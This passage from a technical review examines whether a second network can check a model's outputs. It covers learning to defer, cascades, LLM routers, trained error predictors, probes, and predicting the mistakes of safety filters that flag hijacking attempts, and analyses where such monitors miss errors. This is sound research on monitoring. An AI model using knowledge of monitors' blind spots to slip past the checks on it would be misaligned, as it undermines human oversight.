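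Charusaie and colleagues' theorem covers yes/no tasks and assumes that both methods find their best models on unlimited data. A large network trained on little data can still make errors, and specialising could change which inputs it gets wrong, so the theorem doesn't prove that specialising is useless for large checkers. It does mean that a large checker's capacity alone gives little reason to expect a gain from specialising.

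They also noted that staged training can train the predictor on examples the expert has never seen, while joint training needs the expert's answer to every example. This advantage matters when the expert is a radiologist whose time is expensive, but less when the expert is a model being checked, since the developer can run that model on every held-out or fresh example.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

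Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tested joint training on real human answers. Their main system has three models. One estimates the correct answer, another predicts the person's answer, and the third estimates the correct answer given what the person said. The system uses these estimates to decide whether the expected benefit of asking the person outweighs a penalty for asking. The staged version trains each model for its own accuracy, while the joint version trains all three to reduce the whole team's loss, which is its error rate plus the penalty for asking.

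In the first task, volunteers sorted pictures of galaxies into five classes. The training set had 10,000 pictures, and the correct answer was the consensus of more than 30 volunteers. In the second task, a panel of pathologists working under time pressure looked for breast cancer in 127 slides of lymph node tissue. A pathologist with unlimited time supplied the correct answers. The table shows how much joint training reduced the loss compared with staged training, across a range of costs for asking the person.

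| Task | Network | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| Slides | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Slides | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Slides | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% | 0% to 2.3% |

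The gain shrank as the networks grew, as Charusaie and colleagues' theorem would suggest. But Wilder and colleagues also tried a simpler method without the three estimates, and its gain on the galaxies rose from 10–15% with one layer to 29% with two. So capacity isn't the only thing that affects the gain, even among very small networks.

Joint training also helped more when some errors were worse than others. The simpler method had gained nothing on the slides with two layers of 50 units, but it gained up to 10% when Wilder and colleagues doubled the penalty for missing a cancer.

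Wilder and colleagues used two features of the images to find a region that held 10% of the slides but 68% of the pathologists' errors. In that region, the staged model had an error rate of 0.29 and the joint model made no errors. But the region held only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the staged model made about four mistakes there. The joint model did worse than the staged one in another region, where the pathologists were almost always right. Overall, the loss fell by only 2%.

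### Harmless relocation

Moving the joint model's errors to slides the pathologists get right is harmless if the rule sends those slides to the pathologists, because the model's answers to them are then never used. A general reward for disagreement, which mostly hurt large ensembles, doesn't direct errors to cases the partner gets right.

If the joint model were used as a second solver that answered every slide, and the hospital investigated each disagreement, its new errors would not be harmless, because they would all be false alarms. A developer who trains c to complement f therefore also needs the rule, and should not treat every disagreement as a warning.

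The partner's strengths also have to stay where they were during training. Suppose the pathologists misjudge 9 of 900 slides in the region they find easy. An ordinary model has an error rate of 5% there and a specialist 25%, but neither matters while the pathologists handle the region. If the pathologists get tired and start to misjudge 90 of these slides, the hospital may want a second opinion. If the errors are independent, the ordinary model would repeat four or five of the 90 mistakes and the specialist about 22. The specialist would also contradict about 200 correct diagnoses, against 40 for the ordinary model. (These figures are invented, but changes of this size do happen.)

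*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of the healthy cases in the early morning, but only 71.7% by late morning. Mou and colleagues built systems that account for such changes, either by learning a separate rule for each point in a session or by following the expert's recent record. They tested the systems on simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of real people.

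| Task | Standard deferral | Separate rule for each point | Expert's recent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, accuracy with the annotator who changed most | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Chest X-rays, average AUROC | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |

AUROC is the chance that a case with the condition gets a higher score than a case without it. Mou and colleagues exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain on real X-rays would probably be smaller. On the photographs, they also replayed the annotators' actual answers, and the gains were similar.

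Most of the benefit came from learning the expert's usual pattern. Without feedback on whether the expert had been right, the system's accuracy on the photographs fell by at most 0.36 points. That feedback is more useful when the expert changes unexpectedly, but a deferral system collects it only on cases it sends to the expert. A system that has stopped deferring therefore can't detect that the expert has recovered. The same problem arises if f is the expert and the rule has learned not to send it some kind of input.

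### When the expert is another model

Most work on deferral between models aims to save computing power. In a *cascade*, a small model answers first and passes the inputs it is unsure about to a larger one, which serves as the expert. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) trains the small model to be confident when it is right and to spread its probability evenly over all answers when it is wrong. Giving more weight to the second aim made the small model better at choosing what to pass on but less accurate overall. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as unlearning the hard inputs and concentrating on the easy ones.

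The small model in this kind of cascade specialises in easy inputs, which the large model also gets right, whereas a checker needs to be right where the large model is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the small model repeats every mistake the large one makes, which would give it a miss rate of 100% as a checker. Such a cascade can be nearly as accurate as the large model with less computation, but it can't correct the large model's errors.

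A developer who already has both models can train just the rule. One way is to give each example a score of 1 if only c is right, −1 if only f is right and 0 otherwise, and train the rule to predict the score. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) compared this with several other methods, including one that defers when c's confidence is low. The methods did about equally well on clean data, but they differed when f was a specialist that had seen only a fifth of the training examples outside its field. On skin images, the confidence method did extremely badly, presumably because c passed on inputs that f didn't know either. Predicting the score was one of the best methods there, but it failed on pathology images. Using f's record is therefore most important when f has large blind spots, which is also when the methods are least reliable.

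Mozannar and Sontag's loss has another problem when there are several experts. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that each added expert lowers the network's outputs for the answers themselves. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and every expert is right 80% of the time. With one expert, the best outputs for the two answers are 0.39 and 0.17. With five, they are 0.14 and 0.06. The gap shrinks from 0.22 to 0.08, which makes it harder for the network to learn which answer is correct. When the researchers added experts on different dog breeds to an image classifier, the whole system's accuracy fell, although the experts as a group knew more. Their remedy counts only one expert per training example, the one the network rates highest among those that were right.

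Language-model routers, which choose one of several models to answer each question, have trouble identifying the questions on which a usually weaker model would do better. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that routers picked a model that answered wrongly 5.3 to 12.1 times as often on hard questions as on easy ones. Some increase is unavoidable, because fewer models answer hard questions correctly. But the routers also chose the model that was best overall far more often than its share of right answers on those questions justified. Similarly, a rule for choosing between f and c that has learned only that f is usually better will keep f's answer even when f is wrong.

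The right amount of deferral can vary within one task. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a chain of judge models in which each judge sent the items it was least confident about to the next. For three types of false statement, accuracy peaked when the first judge deferred on 20–30% of the items. For another type, every amount of deferral the researchers tried lowered accuracy. The peak accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best deferral rates using the same items they used to measure accuracy.

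### Routing on unfamiliar inputs

A routing rule learned from one kind of data may send other kinds of input to the wrong model. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026), Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann applied Rabanser and colleagues' method to CIFAR-10. On clean images, the small model alone was 75.2% accurate, the large one 94.1% and the cascade 92.2%. When Mitra and colleagues added noise to the images, the cascade's accuracy fell to between 38% and 58%, depending on the amount. With the least noise, the large model alone was right 84% of the time. They estimate that better routing could have recovered about 19 points of the cascade's accuracy.

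In another test, they degraded the images gradually over 30 frames. Accuracy fell to 80–85%, so the small model should have passed on more images. Instead, the share it passed on dropped from 50.5% to 34–39%. On a harder task with 100 categories, heavy noise reduced both models to about 10% accuracy or less, so no rule for passing images on could have helped.

Learned deferral rules may be more fragile than simple measures of uncertainty. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared the two on detecting glaucoma in photographs of the retina. If a system defers the right images, its accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more. With two learned methods, accuracy rose at first but began to fall once about 15% of images were deferred in one case and 40% in the other. One of these methods had learned to defer mostly images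 that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. On noisy images, its accuracy fell at every rate of deferral, so it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. Accuracy still rose with deferral for two of the five uncertainty measures. The comparison covered only one data set and two learned methods, but it suggests a risk in training a rule on f's errors. If most of those errors have the same correct answer, the rule may learn to recognise that answer instead of the errors.

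Routers for language models also lose accuracy on new kinds of question. *SeLMRoute* (2026) found a drop when a whole data set was left out of the router's training, and a larger one when a whole subject area was left out. The choice of features affects the size of the loss. *ODAR* (2026) trained two estimators of difficulty on mathematics and tested them on programming. The one that used 24 hand-designed features kept 92.4% of its routing accuracy, while the other, a language model that took the text itself as input, kept 76.1%.

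*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) compared routers on unfamiliar questions and found none that did better than always using the best single model. To do better, a router has to find questions that the best model gets wrong and a weaker one gets right. Some of these cases may be luck, since a language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Before training a rule on them, a developer should run both models several times to see which differences last.

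One partial safeguard is to distrust the rule on inputs unlike its training data. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) describes a rule that could wrongly predict a low risk of error on data from a new river. To guard against this, the system assumes at least a 50% risk of error for any input farther from the training data than 95% of the training examples, however confident the model is. If the reviewer is perfect, the system then sends such an input for review whenever an error would cost more than twice as much as the review. This doesn't help if the inputs look the same but the correct answers have changed. It also needs a reviewer who is reliable on the new inputs, and a second model trained on the same data as the first may not be.

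## Can a network learn to predict another network's mistakes?

An error predictor only estimates whether f's answer is wrong. It doesn't have to answer f's questions or choose between two answers. For example, a network could learn that f often confuses huskies with wolves in snowy pictures, and flag those pictures without being able to tell the animals apart.

On yes/no tasks, the checker c does almost the same job as a second solver. If the model f answers "yes" and c predicts that f is wrong, c has in effect answered "no". With 1,000 possible answers, predicting that f is wrong leaves 999 possibilities, so c can flag an input that neither model could classify.

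### Inputs, target and threshold

*Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (Luo, Wong and colleagues, 2021) sets the predictor's target for each labelled example to 1 if the model being checked answered it correctly and 0 if not. *PRISM* (2026) takes these labels from held-out examples, because otherwise the predictor would learn to overestimate how often that model is correct.

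The predictors' inputs vary more than their target. The predictor in *PRISM* receives measures such as f's confidence and the disagreement between models. Predictors for language models usually read both the question and the answer, and some read f's hidden states. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) give their predictor only the image, so it can run without f. They report that it separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but some of their numbers are impossible. For example, they report 92.54% accuracy on 70% of one set of test images when they combine their predictor with f's confidence. Their f is right on only 64.08% of the full set, so its accuracy on any 70% of the images cannot exceed 91.54%.

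Since errors are rare, c may learn to approve everything. Luo and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, predictors trained with three common loss functions approved nearly all of the right answers and nearly all of the wrong ones. They designed a new loss function to separate the two groups. A simpler remedy is to fill half of every training batch with f's errors.

Balanced batches change the meaning of c's output. Let ε be f's error rate, r the actual risk that f is wrong on some input, and q the risk that c reports after training on balanced data. If c has learned well, then

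q/(1 − q) = r/(1 − r) × (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.05, the last factor is 19, so c outputs a risk of 50% for an input whose actual risk is 5%. A threshold of 50% therefore flags every input whose risk is above f's average.

Whether 50% is a good threshold for c's output depends on how harmful an unflagged error is compared with a false alarm. If it is k times as harmful, c should flag an input when r is above 1/(k + 1). For k = 19 that is 5%, which matches the 50% threshold. For k = 4 it is 20%, and the developer should raise the threshold on c's output to 83%.

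A coincident failure is now an error that c approves. The *recall* of c on wrong outputs is the share of f's wrong outputs that c flags, and the miss rate m is 1 minus this recall. Some researchers instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of wrong outputs that c flags and the share of right outputs that it approves. If a is the share of right outputs that c flags, balanced accuracy is 1 − (m + a)/2. A checker that approves everything or guesses at random scores 50%.

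### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as errors

Many monitoring systems look for inputs that differ from f's training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is the wrong target and that good results on it can give a false impression of safety. A network that has only seen photographs may recognise a pencil sketch of an elephant but fail on an ordinary photograph of a dog. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions for camera systems that help aircraft land.

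Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are also rather poor at finding errors. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that these detectors consistently do worse than f's own confidence, the probability f gives to its top answer. Shin and Kim's explanation is that the detectors mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the confidence already reflects.

Shin and Kim found one measure of unfamiliarity that did add useful information to f's confidence. They removed the 512 directions in which f's internal features vary most, then used the remaining directions to measure how far an image lies from the correctly classified training images of the class f chose. Combining this distance with f's confidence matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images. The method trains no second network, so a trained error predictor should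 have to beat it, or at least beat plain confidence.

### A mentor for image classifiers

Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, ran one of the most detailed studies of trained error predictors. They call f the "mentee" and c the "mentor". In their experiments f is either ResNet50, a convolutional network, or ViT, a transformer. The mentor sees the same image as f but not f's answer, and it has two output branches with a loss for each. One branch imitates f by predicting the probability f gives to every category, with a loss L_d for the mismatch. The other predicts whether f is right, with an ordinary yes/no loss L_r. The total is

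αL_r + (1 − α)L_d, where α = (n/N)^q.

Here n is the current epoch, N is the total number of epochs (30), and q controls how quickly α rises to 1. As α rises, the mentor shifts from mainly imitating f to learning only to predict f's errors. Halfway through training, the two losses have equal weight if q = 1, but the yes/no loss has an eighth of the weight if q = 3.

When Han and Zhang removed imitation from ResNet50 mentors, balanced accuracy fell from 64.9% to 59.3% on CIFAR-10, from 63.6% to 56.1% on CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 categories), and from 63.1% to 61.8% on ImageNet. Imitating only f's chosen answer instead of all its probabilities lowered balanced accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the method would still work for a developer who can't see those probabilities.

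The main question was which errors to train on. Han and Zhang compared three sources:

- ordinary images that f had not trained on
- corrupted images, with speckle noise, blur, spatter or saturated colours
- adversarial images, with small changes to the pixels that an attack computes from f's own parameters to make f fail.

Some attacks fail, so the model being checked still gets some adversarial images right. Each training batch had equal numbers of images that the model got right and wrong. Han and Zhang tested each mentor on all three kinds of image, made from originals that the mentor had not seen.

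Mentors did best on all three data sets when they trained on adversarial images, but the attack had to be weak. On CIFAR-10, a ViT mentor reached 74.3% when the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. With a limit of 8/255, it reached 49.7%, about the same as guessing.

Han and Zhang argue that slightly altered images help the mentor because they lie close to f's decision boundary and so show where it is. The number of errors may matter too. ResNet50 is 97% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so 7,000 of them contain only about 210 errors for the mentor to learn from. A weak attack produces more errors, but a strong one may leave very few correct answers, which would be just as unhelpful. Adding ordinary and noisy images to the adversarial ones raised balanced accuracy from 74.3% to 77.5%, though this also tripled the amount of data. Training on all nine types of test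 image raised it to 78.4%.

Their best mentor for ImageNet was a ViT trained on weakly attacked images. Its balanced accuracy was 70.4%, while the best of seven earlier methods, Luo and colleagues' predictor, reached 66.7%. The table breaks this down with ResNet50 as f. The "confidence" row shows a method that flags an image when f gives its top answer a probability of 70% or less.

| Error predictor | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Adversarial images | Overall |
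|---|---|---|---|---|
| f's confidence | 77.5% | 73.2% | 56.1% | 65.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | 68.6% | 68.4% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| Best mentor | 73.3% | 69.0% | 71.6% | 70.4% |

The mentor's lead comes entirely from the adversarial images. On ordinary and corrupted images, f's confidence did better, and it needs no extra training. This is hard to see in the overall figure, which averages 25 test sets, 12 of them adversarial and only one ordinary. A developer who expects ordinary photographs and no attackers would do better to use f's confidence.

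Confidence fails to predict f's mistakes under attack because an attack can make f confidently wrong. The mentor has different parameters, and nobody designed these attacks to fool it. An attacker who knew about the mentor could try to fool both networks at once, which would probably remove some of the mentor's advantage.

Even 70.4% leaves a lot of work for reviewers. If m and a are equal, each is 29.6%. In the running example of 10,000 questions and 500 errors, the mentor would catch 352 errors and raise about 2,800 false alarms, or eight for every error caught.

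Han and Zhang also tested the ImageNet mentor on five image sets of kinds not in its training data. Balanced accuracy was 70–71% on objects with swapped backgrounds, but only 62% on artistic pictures and 63% on sketches. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, a mentor trained for that task averaged 81.8%, but its score fell to 56.9% when the colours were saturated.

### Hard images or f's own weaknesses?

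Han and Zhang took 324 mentors that had learned from one classifier's errors and tested them on the other classifier. Most did about as well as before. Their counts for the best mentor, which learned only from ResNet50, help to explain this. The table covers 15,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. (The last row is an estimate from the mentor's balanced accuracy.)

| Photographs | Number | Flagged by the mentor |
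|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers wrong | 2,225 | 78.7% |
| Only ResNet50 wrong | 1,352 | 78.0% |
| Only ViT wrong | 561 | 76.5% |
| Both right | 10,862 | about 29% |

The mentor flagged the 561 photographs that ViT misclassified and ResNet50 classified correctly almost as often as it flagged ResNet50's errors. It seems to have learned which photographs are hard for image classifiers in general, and little that is specific to ResNet50. For someone using it to check ResNet50, its flags on those 561 photographs are false alarms.

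The same counts allow a comparison between the mentor and a ViT that simply classifies every photograph and flags any disagreement with ResNet50. This ViT would be wrong on 62% of ResNet50's errors. It would catch the 1,352 it classified correctly, plus any others where the two wrong answers differ, and raise 561 false alarms. The mentor catches about 2,800 errors and raises about 3,600 false alarms, so it is the better checker only if a missed error does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm.

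Han and Zhang argue that the mentor does not share f's weaknesses, and show sample images on which the two networks attend to different areas. A few images are weak evidence. The mentor's miss rate on ordinary photographs is more informative, because it is about 22% and nearly the same whether or not ViT also fails.

### Predicting the errors of safety filters

A developer would usually train an error predictor on one dataset and use it on another. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested this with safety filters, which flag harmful requests and attempts to hijack an AI system. Privacy rules often stop people from reading what customers send and labelling the filter's errors on it, so the predictor has to learn from public data.

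Faulkner and colleagues held out each of 13 public data sets in turn, trained a predictor on the other 12, and had it judge the filter's decisions on the held-out set. The predictor received the text and the filter's decision, but nothing from inside the filter. The table shows the average share of each filter's errors that the predictors caught.

| Filter | Filter's accuracy | GPT-5.4 with ten examples | Fine-tuned models | Small network on text embeddings |
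|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 70–73% | 39–59% | 49% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 57–62% | 13–36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 62–67% | 32–51% | 29% |

GPT-5.4 received only instructions and ten examples of the filter's right and wrong decisions. Its miss rate ranged from 27% to 43% across three ways of choosing the examples. The fine-tuned models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained on thousands of the filter's decisions, had miss rates of 41% to 87%.

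The comparison changes several things at once, so it is only weak evidence that training on a filter's errors transfers badly. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than the fine-tuned models. Faulkner and colleagues neither fine-tuned it nor prompted the smaller models with ten examples, so they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. They also adjusted only a small part of each fine-tuned model's parameters. They gave GPT-5.4 roughly equal numbers of right and wrong decisions, but appear to have used an ordinary 50% threshold for the fine-tuned models. A lower threshold would have caught more errors but raised more false alarms.

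GPT-5.4 may have been classifying the text itself rather than predicting the filter's errors. The filters give yes/no decisions, so judging whether a decision is right amounts to classifying the text again. Reversing the filter's decision whenever GPT-5.4 called it wrong would raise average accuracy from 58% to 82–84% for Granite Guardian, and from 69% to 81–83% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard. A large model that recognises attacks better than the filter would produce the same result. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 working as a filter without seeing the first filter's decision. Including it would show whether the ten examples of past errors contribute anything.

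Averages over 13 data sets also hide large differences. For Qwen3Guard, the three versions of GPT-5.4 beat the policy of always trusting the filter on only six to eight of the data sets. For Granite Guardian, they beat it on 10 or 11, and two of the three versions failed on the same two data sets, one of hijacking attempts sent by email and one of harmless requests. The filter may have made few errors on the harmless requests, so most predicted errors would be false alarms. Faulkner and colleagues report that predictors shared failures more generally, so a second predictor would not necessarily cover the gaps of the first.

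The trained predictors were better at ranking decisions than at estimating risk. Their probability estimates were off by an average of 20 percentage points or more. But when Faulkner and colleagues sorted decisions by predicted reliability, the best predictor for each filter could approve 24–36% of all decisions with an error rate of at most 10%. Across all the pooled decisions, the filters were wrong 33–44% of the time. A developer could automatically approve the top of such a ranking and send the rest to a stronger model, provided someone has tested the cut-off on similar data.

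### A new benchmark for code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports even less transfer. Two language models, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss, wrote programs and then gave a yes/no verdict on whether each program was correct. Their balanced accuracies were mediocre, between 57% and 74%. The researchers then tried to predict which verdicts were right, so f here is the judging model.

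Two of Campos and colleagues' predictors are *probes*, simple classifiers that take the judge's hidden states as input. One uses the entire hidden state at some layer, and the other, the value probe, uses only six directions in it. They found these directions by copying parts of the hidden state from one program's evaluation into another's and looking for the directions that changed the verdict.

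The two benchmarks were LiveCodeBench, which has competition problems, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the chance that a right verdict gets a higher score than a wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Each column head names the benchmark used for training, then the one used for testing.

| Judge and predictor | Live → Live | Live → Big | Big → Big | Big → Live |
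|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, own confidence | 0.672 | 0.552 | 0.555 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder, full probe | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.740 | 0.485 | 0.579 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss, own confidence | 0.569 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.544 |
| gpt-oss, full probe | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.507 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.605 |

No predictor transferred reliably between competition problems and practical tasks. The clearest failure was the full probe for gpt-oss, which scored 0.829 on competition problems but slightly worse than guessing on practical tasks. The value probe for Qwen3-Coder kept its accuracy only from practical tasks to competition problems, where it was slightly better than the judge's confidence, which requires almost no training.

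Changing the programming language lowered the probes' scores less. When Campos and colleagues trained on programs in one language and tested on another, the full probe's score for Qwen3-Coder fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while the value probe's fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. The value probe had no such advantage with gpt-oss. These tests used problems from the same competitions, which may be why changing the language had a smaller effect.

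Much of that signal reflected how hard the problem was. When the language changed, the trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder scored only about 0.62 at telling right verdicts from wrong ones on the same problem. In a related test, probes predicted whether the program itself was correct. One that read Qwen3-Coder's hidden state before the model had written any code scored 0.891, and one that read it after the model had seen the finished program scored 0.886. Such a predictor can help decide which problems need testing, but it isn't much help in choosing which of ten attempts at a problem to trust.

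Probes trained to detect mathematical errors also transfer poorly to commonsense questions. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes on a language model's hidden states as the model solved mathematics problems. These probes scored 0.54–0.55 on commonsense questions, compared with 0.63–0.69 for probes trained on commonsense questions. The paper suggests that the hidden states represent errors differently in the two subjects.

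### One predictor for many language models

If error predictors mostly learn what is hard for models in general, a developer could train one on the records of several models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, did this with a predictor based on Qwen3-8B. It learned from eight models' answers to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and it received the question, the answer and the name of the model that wrote it. (Similar predictors, often called verifiers, can also supply rewards for training a model.)

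The shared predictor was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one model each. It also worked on models that were not in its training data. For Phi-3-mini it was right 80.0% of the time, against 78.7% for a predictor trained on that model's own record. For Qwen3-32B the two predictors were about equally accurate, at 87.1% and 87.3%. So a developer who replaces f with a new version may not need a new error predictor straight away.

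Xiao and colleagues tested the MMLU predictor on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Changing the data set caused more problems than changing the model.

| Predictor, tested on TriviaQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, asked directly | 82.7% | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.023 | 0.895 |
| Trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.105 | 0.896 |
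| Trained on MMLU, then recalibrated | 84.4% | 0.031 | 0.896 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share of right answers. The ranking carried over fully, but the probabilities didn't, so a threshold chosen on MMLU would be wrong on TriviaQA. Recalibrating with 5% of the TriviaQA data fixed this, but recalibration requires labelled answers from the new data, which users of Faulkner and colleagues' safety filters would not have.

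This is a much better result than the one for code. One possible reason is that both tests consist largely of factual questions. Another is that the predictor can use its own knowledge of the answers. Xiao and colleagues tested this by hiding parts of its input. Showing it f's chosen option as well as the question raised accuracy by about 7 points, which suggests that it was checking the option against what it knew. Including the wording of the full answer raised it further. A version that saw only the question and the chosen option lost 2.6 points when the researchers removed the models' names during training, so knowing which model had answered helped only a little.

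A predictor's own ability matters more than any special insight into the model it checks. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B each learned to judge both models' answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Qwen also scored higher on MMLU, 83.5% against 78.3%. When they couldn't see the answers, the two predicted either model's errors about equally well.

These results also help with the confound in the safety-filter study. Five similar examples from Gemma3-27B's record raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy at predicting Gemma3-27B's errors by 2.6 points but barely helped the smaller Qwen3-8B, so a large model seems to make better use of examples in a prompt. On familiar data, however, the fine-tuned 8B predictor was slightly more accurate than the prompted 32B model (83.6% against 83.3%) and ranked answers much better. Fine-tuning can therefore make up for a model's smaller size when the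 data stay the same. The safety-filter results suggest that much of this benefit may be lost on new data, but nobody has tested this by running both methods on one model.

An error predictor that relies on difficulty and its own knowledge can miss mistakes on problems that don't look hard. For example, Ron and colleagues found that many AI-written programs make the same mistake when finding the smallest circle around three points. The problem does not look unusually hard, and a predictor built on a similar language model may also treat the wrong method as correct and approve the error. Examples of this mistake in the training data could correct that, but only if someone had already noticed that f makes it.

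## Do the shared failures disappear, or move to inputs neither model has seen?

Extra weight on f's errors can make shared failures rarer on inputs like those in the error set. It gives no reason to expect fewer of them on inputs unlike anything in the training data, and it can even create new ones there. f's errors are of three kinds:

- *Known errors* are the examples in the error set.
- *Familiar errors* are new ones of the same kind. If the error set contains gulls in forests, a mistake about another gull in another forest is a familiar error.
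- *Unfamiliar errors* happen on inputs unlike any in the training data.

### What the weights can do

A large network can memorize every known error. A miss rate of zero on the error set therefore shows only that the training worked, and memorizing those errors helps in use only if the same inputs recur.

Extra weight helps most with familiar errors because it can teach c about kinds of input, not just particular inputs, as the swapped images in JTT's error set showed. A developer can measure this effect by holding some of f's errors out of c's training. If c misses 10 of 100 held-out errors, its miss rate on familiar errors is probably between about 5% and 17%.

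Errors on inputs unlike any training example don't influence the training, because the developer minimises a weighted sum of losses and no term in that sum covers such inputs. Raising λ from 10 to 1,000 changes c's answers to them only as a side effect of what c learns from the training examples, which can help or hurt. A checker that has learned to ignore backgrounds may do better on a background it has never seen, or it may rely more on some other clue that fails there.

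### A bound for changed conditions

If the inputs in use are only a different mixture of the old ones, there is a limit to how common shared failures can become. Let p(x) be how often input x occurred in the old data and q(x) how often it occurs in use, and suppose that q(x) is never more than B times p(x). Adding up over the inputs on which both models are wrong gives

P_new(both wrong) = Σ q(x) ≤ B × Σ p(x) = B × P_old(both wrong).

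The bound of 2ηε from the discussion of boosting therefore becomes 2Bηε. For example, 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds on land. If the model is then used on images where half of the birds of each kind are on the "wrong" background, that share rises to about 11.5%, and the share of landbirds on water grows by a similar factor. B is then about 10, provided the images within each group stay the same. If f and c used to fail together on 0.5% of inputs, they now do so on at most 5%.

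The miss rate has no such protection. Suppose f is wrong on 5% of inputs and c misses a tenth of those errors, so both fail on 0.5% of inputs. In the new mixture, these shared failures could rise to 5% of inputs while the errors c used to catch stop occurring. f would still be wrong on 5% of inputs, so a developer who tracked only its accuracy would see no change, but c would now miss every error.

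Where the old data had no examples at all, no value of B is large enough. If a share u of the new inputs is of this sort, and B covers the rest, the most the mathematics can offer is

P_new(both wrong) ≤ u + B × P_old(both wrong).

If 3% of the images come from a new type of camera, f and c could fail together on all of them. The bound also assumes that the correct answer to each input stays the same.

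### Relocation and exposure

If a developer adds the weights and finds that most of the remaining shared failures are unfamiliar errors, there could be two explanations. One is *relocation*, in which c now misses errors of f that it would have caught without the weights. The other is *exposure*, in which those shared failures already existed and make up a larger fraction now that others are gone.

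In the table, f makes 500 familiar and 300 unfamiliar errors on 10,000 new inputs. The numbers are invented.

| Checker | Familiar errors missed | Unfamiliar errors missed | All shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without weights | 250 | 180 | 430 |
| Weighted, with exposure only | 50 | 180 | 230 |
| Weighted, with relocation | 50 | 270 | 320 |

With exposure only, unfamiliar errors rise from 42% to 78% of the shared failures, although the checker misses the same 180 unfamiliar errors as before. Someone who looked only at the shared failures might think they had moved. With relocation, at least 90 of the shared failures are new. The total number of shared failures still falls in this example, so relocation can reduce the benefit of the weights without cancelling it. Telling the two cases apart requires training a second checker without the weights and comparing both checkers on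 the same errors.

### An example with two misleading clues

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels using photographs in which the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The shared failures could move to unseen inputs if there were also a second clue, an ear tag, and some of the training photographs contradicted the background clue but none contradicted the ear tag.

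The training data contain 5,000 camels, all on sand and without tags, and 5,000 cows, all with tags. Of the cows, 4,500 stand on grass and 500 on sand. Suppose f calls an animal a cow only if the photograph shows both grass and a tag. It is then wrong about the 500 cows on sand, an error rate of 5%. Those cows get extra weight in c's training, and c learns to ignore the background and call every tagged animal a cow. On new photographs from the same farms, c catches all of f's errors and raises no false alarms.

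The developer then uses both models in a region where a tenth of the cows have no tag, whatever the background. The table shows the results for 5,000 cows. Every model still classifies the camels correctly. The last three columns are possible checkers, two of them trained without weights. Of those two, one learned the same rule as f and the other uses only the background.

| Cows | Number | f | Unweighted, same rule as f | Unweighted, background only | Weighted, tag only |
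|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, tag | 4,050 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Sand, tag | 450 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Grass, no tag | 450 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
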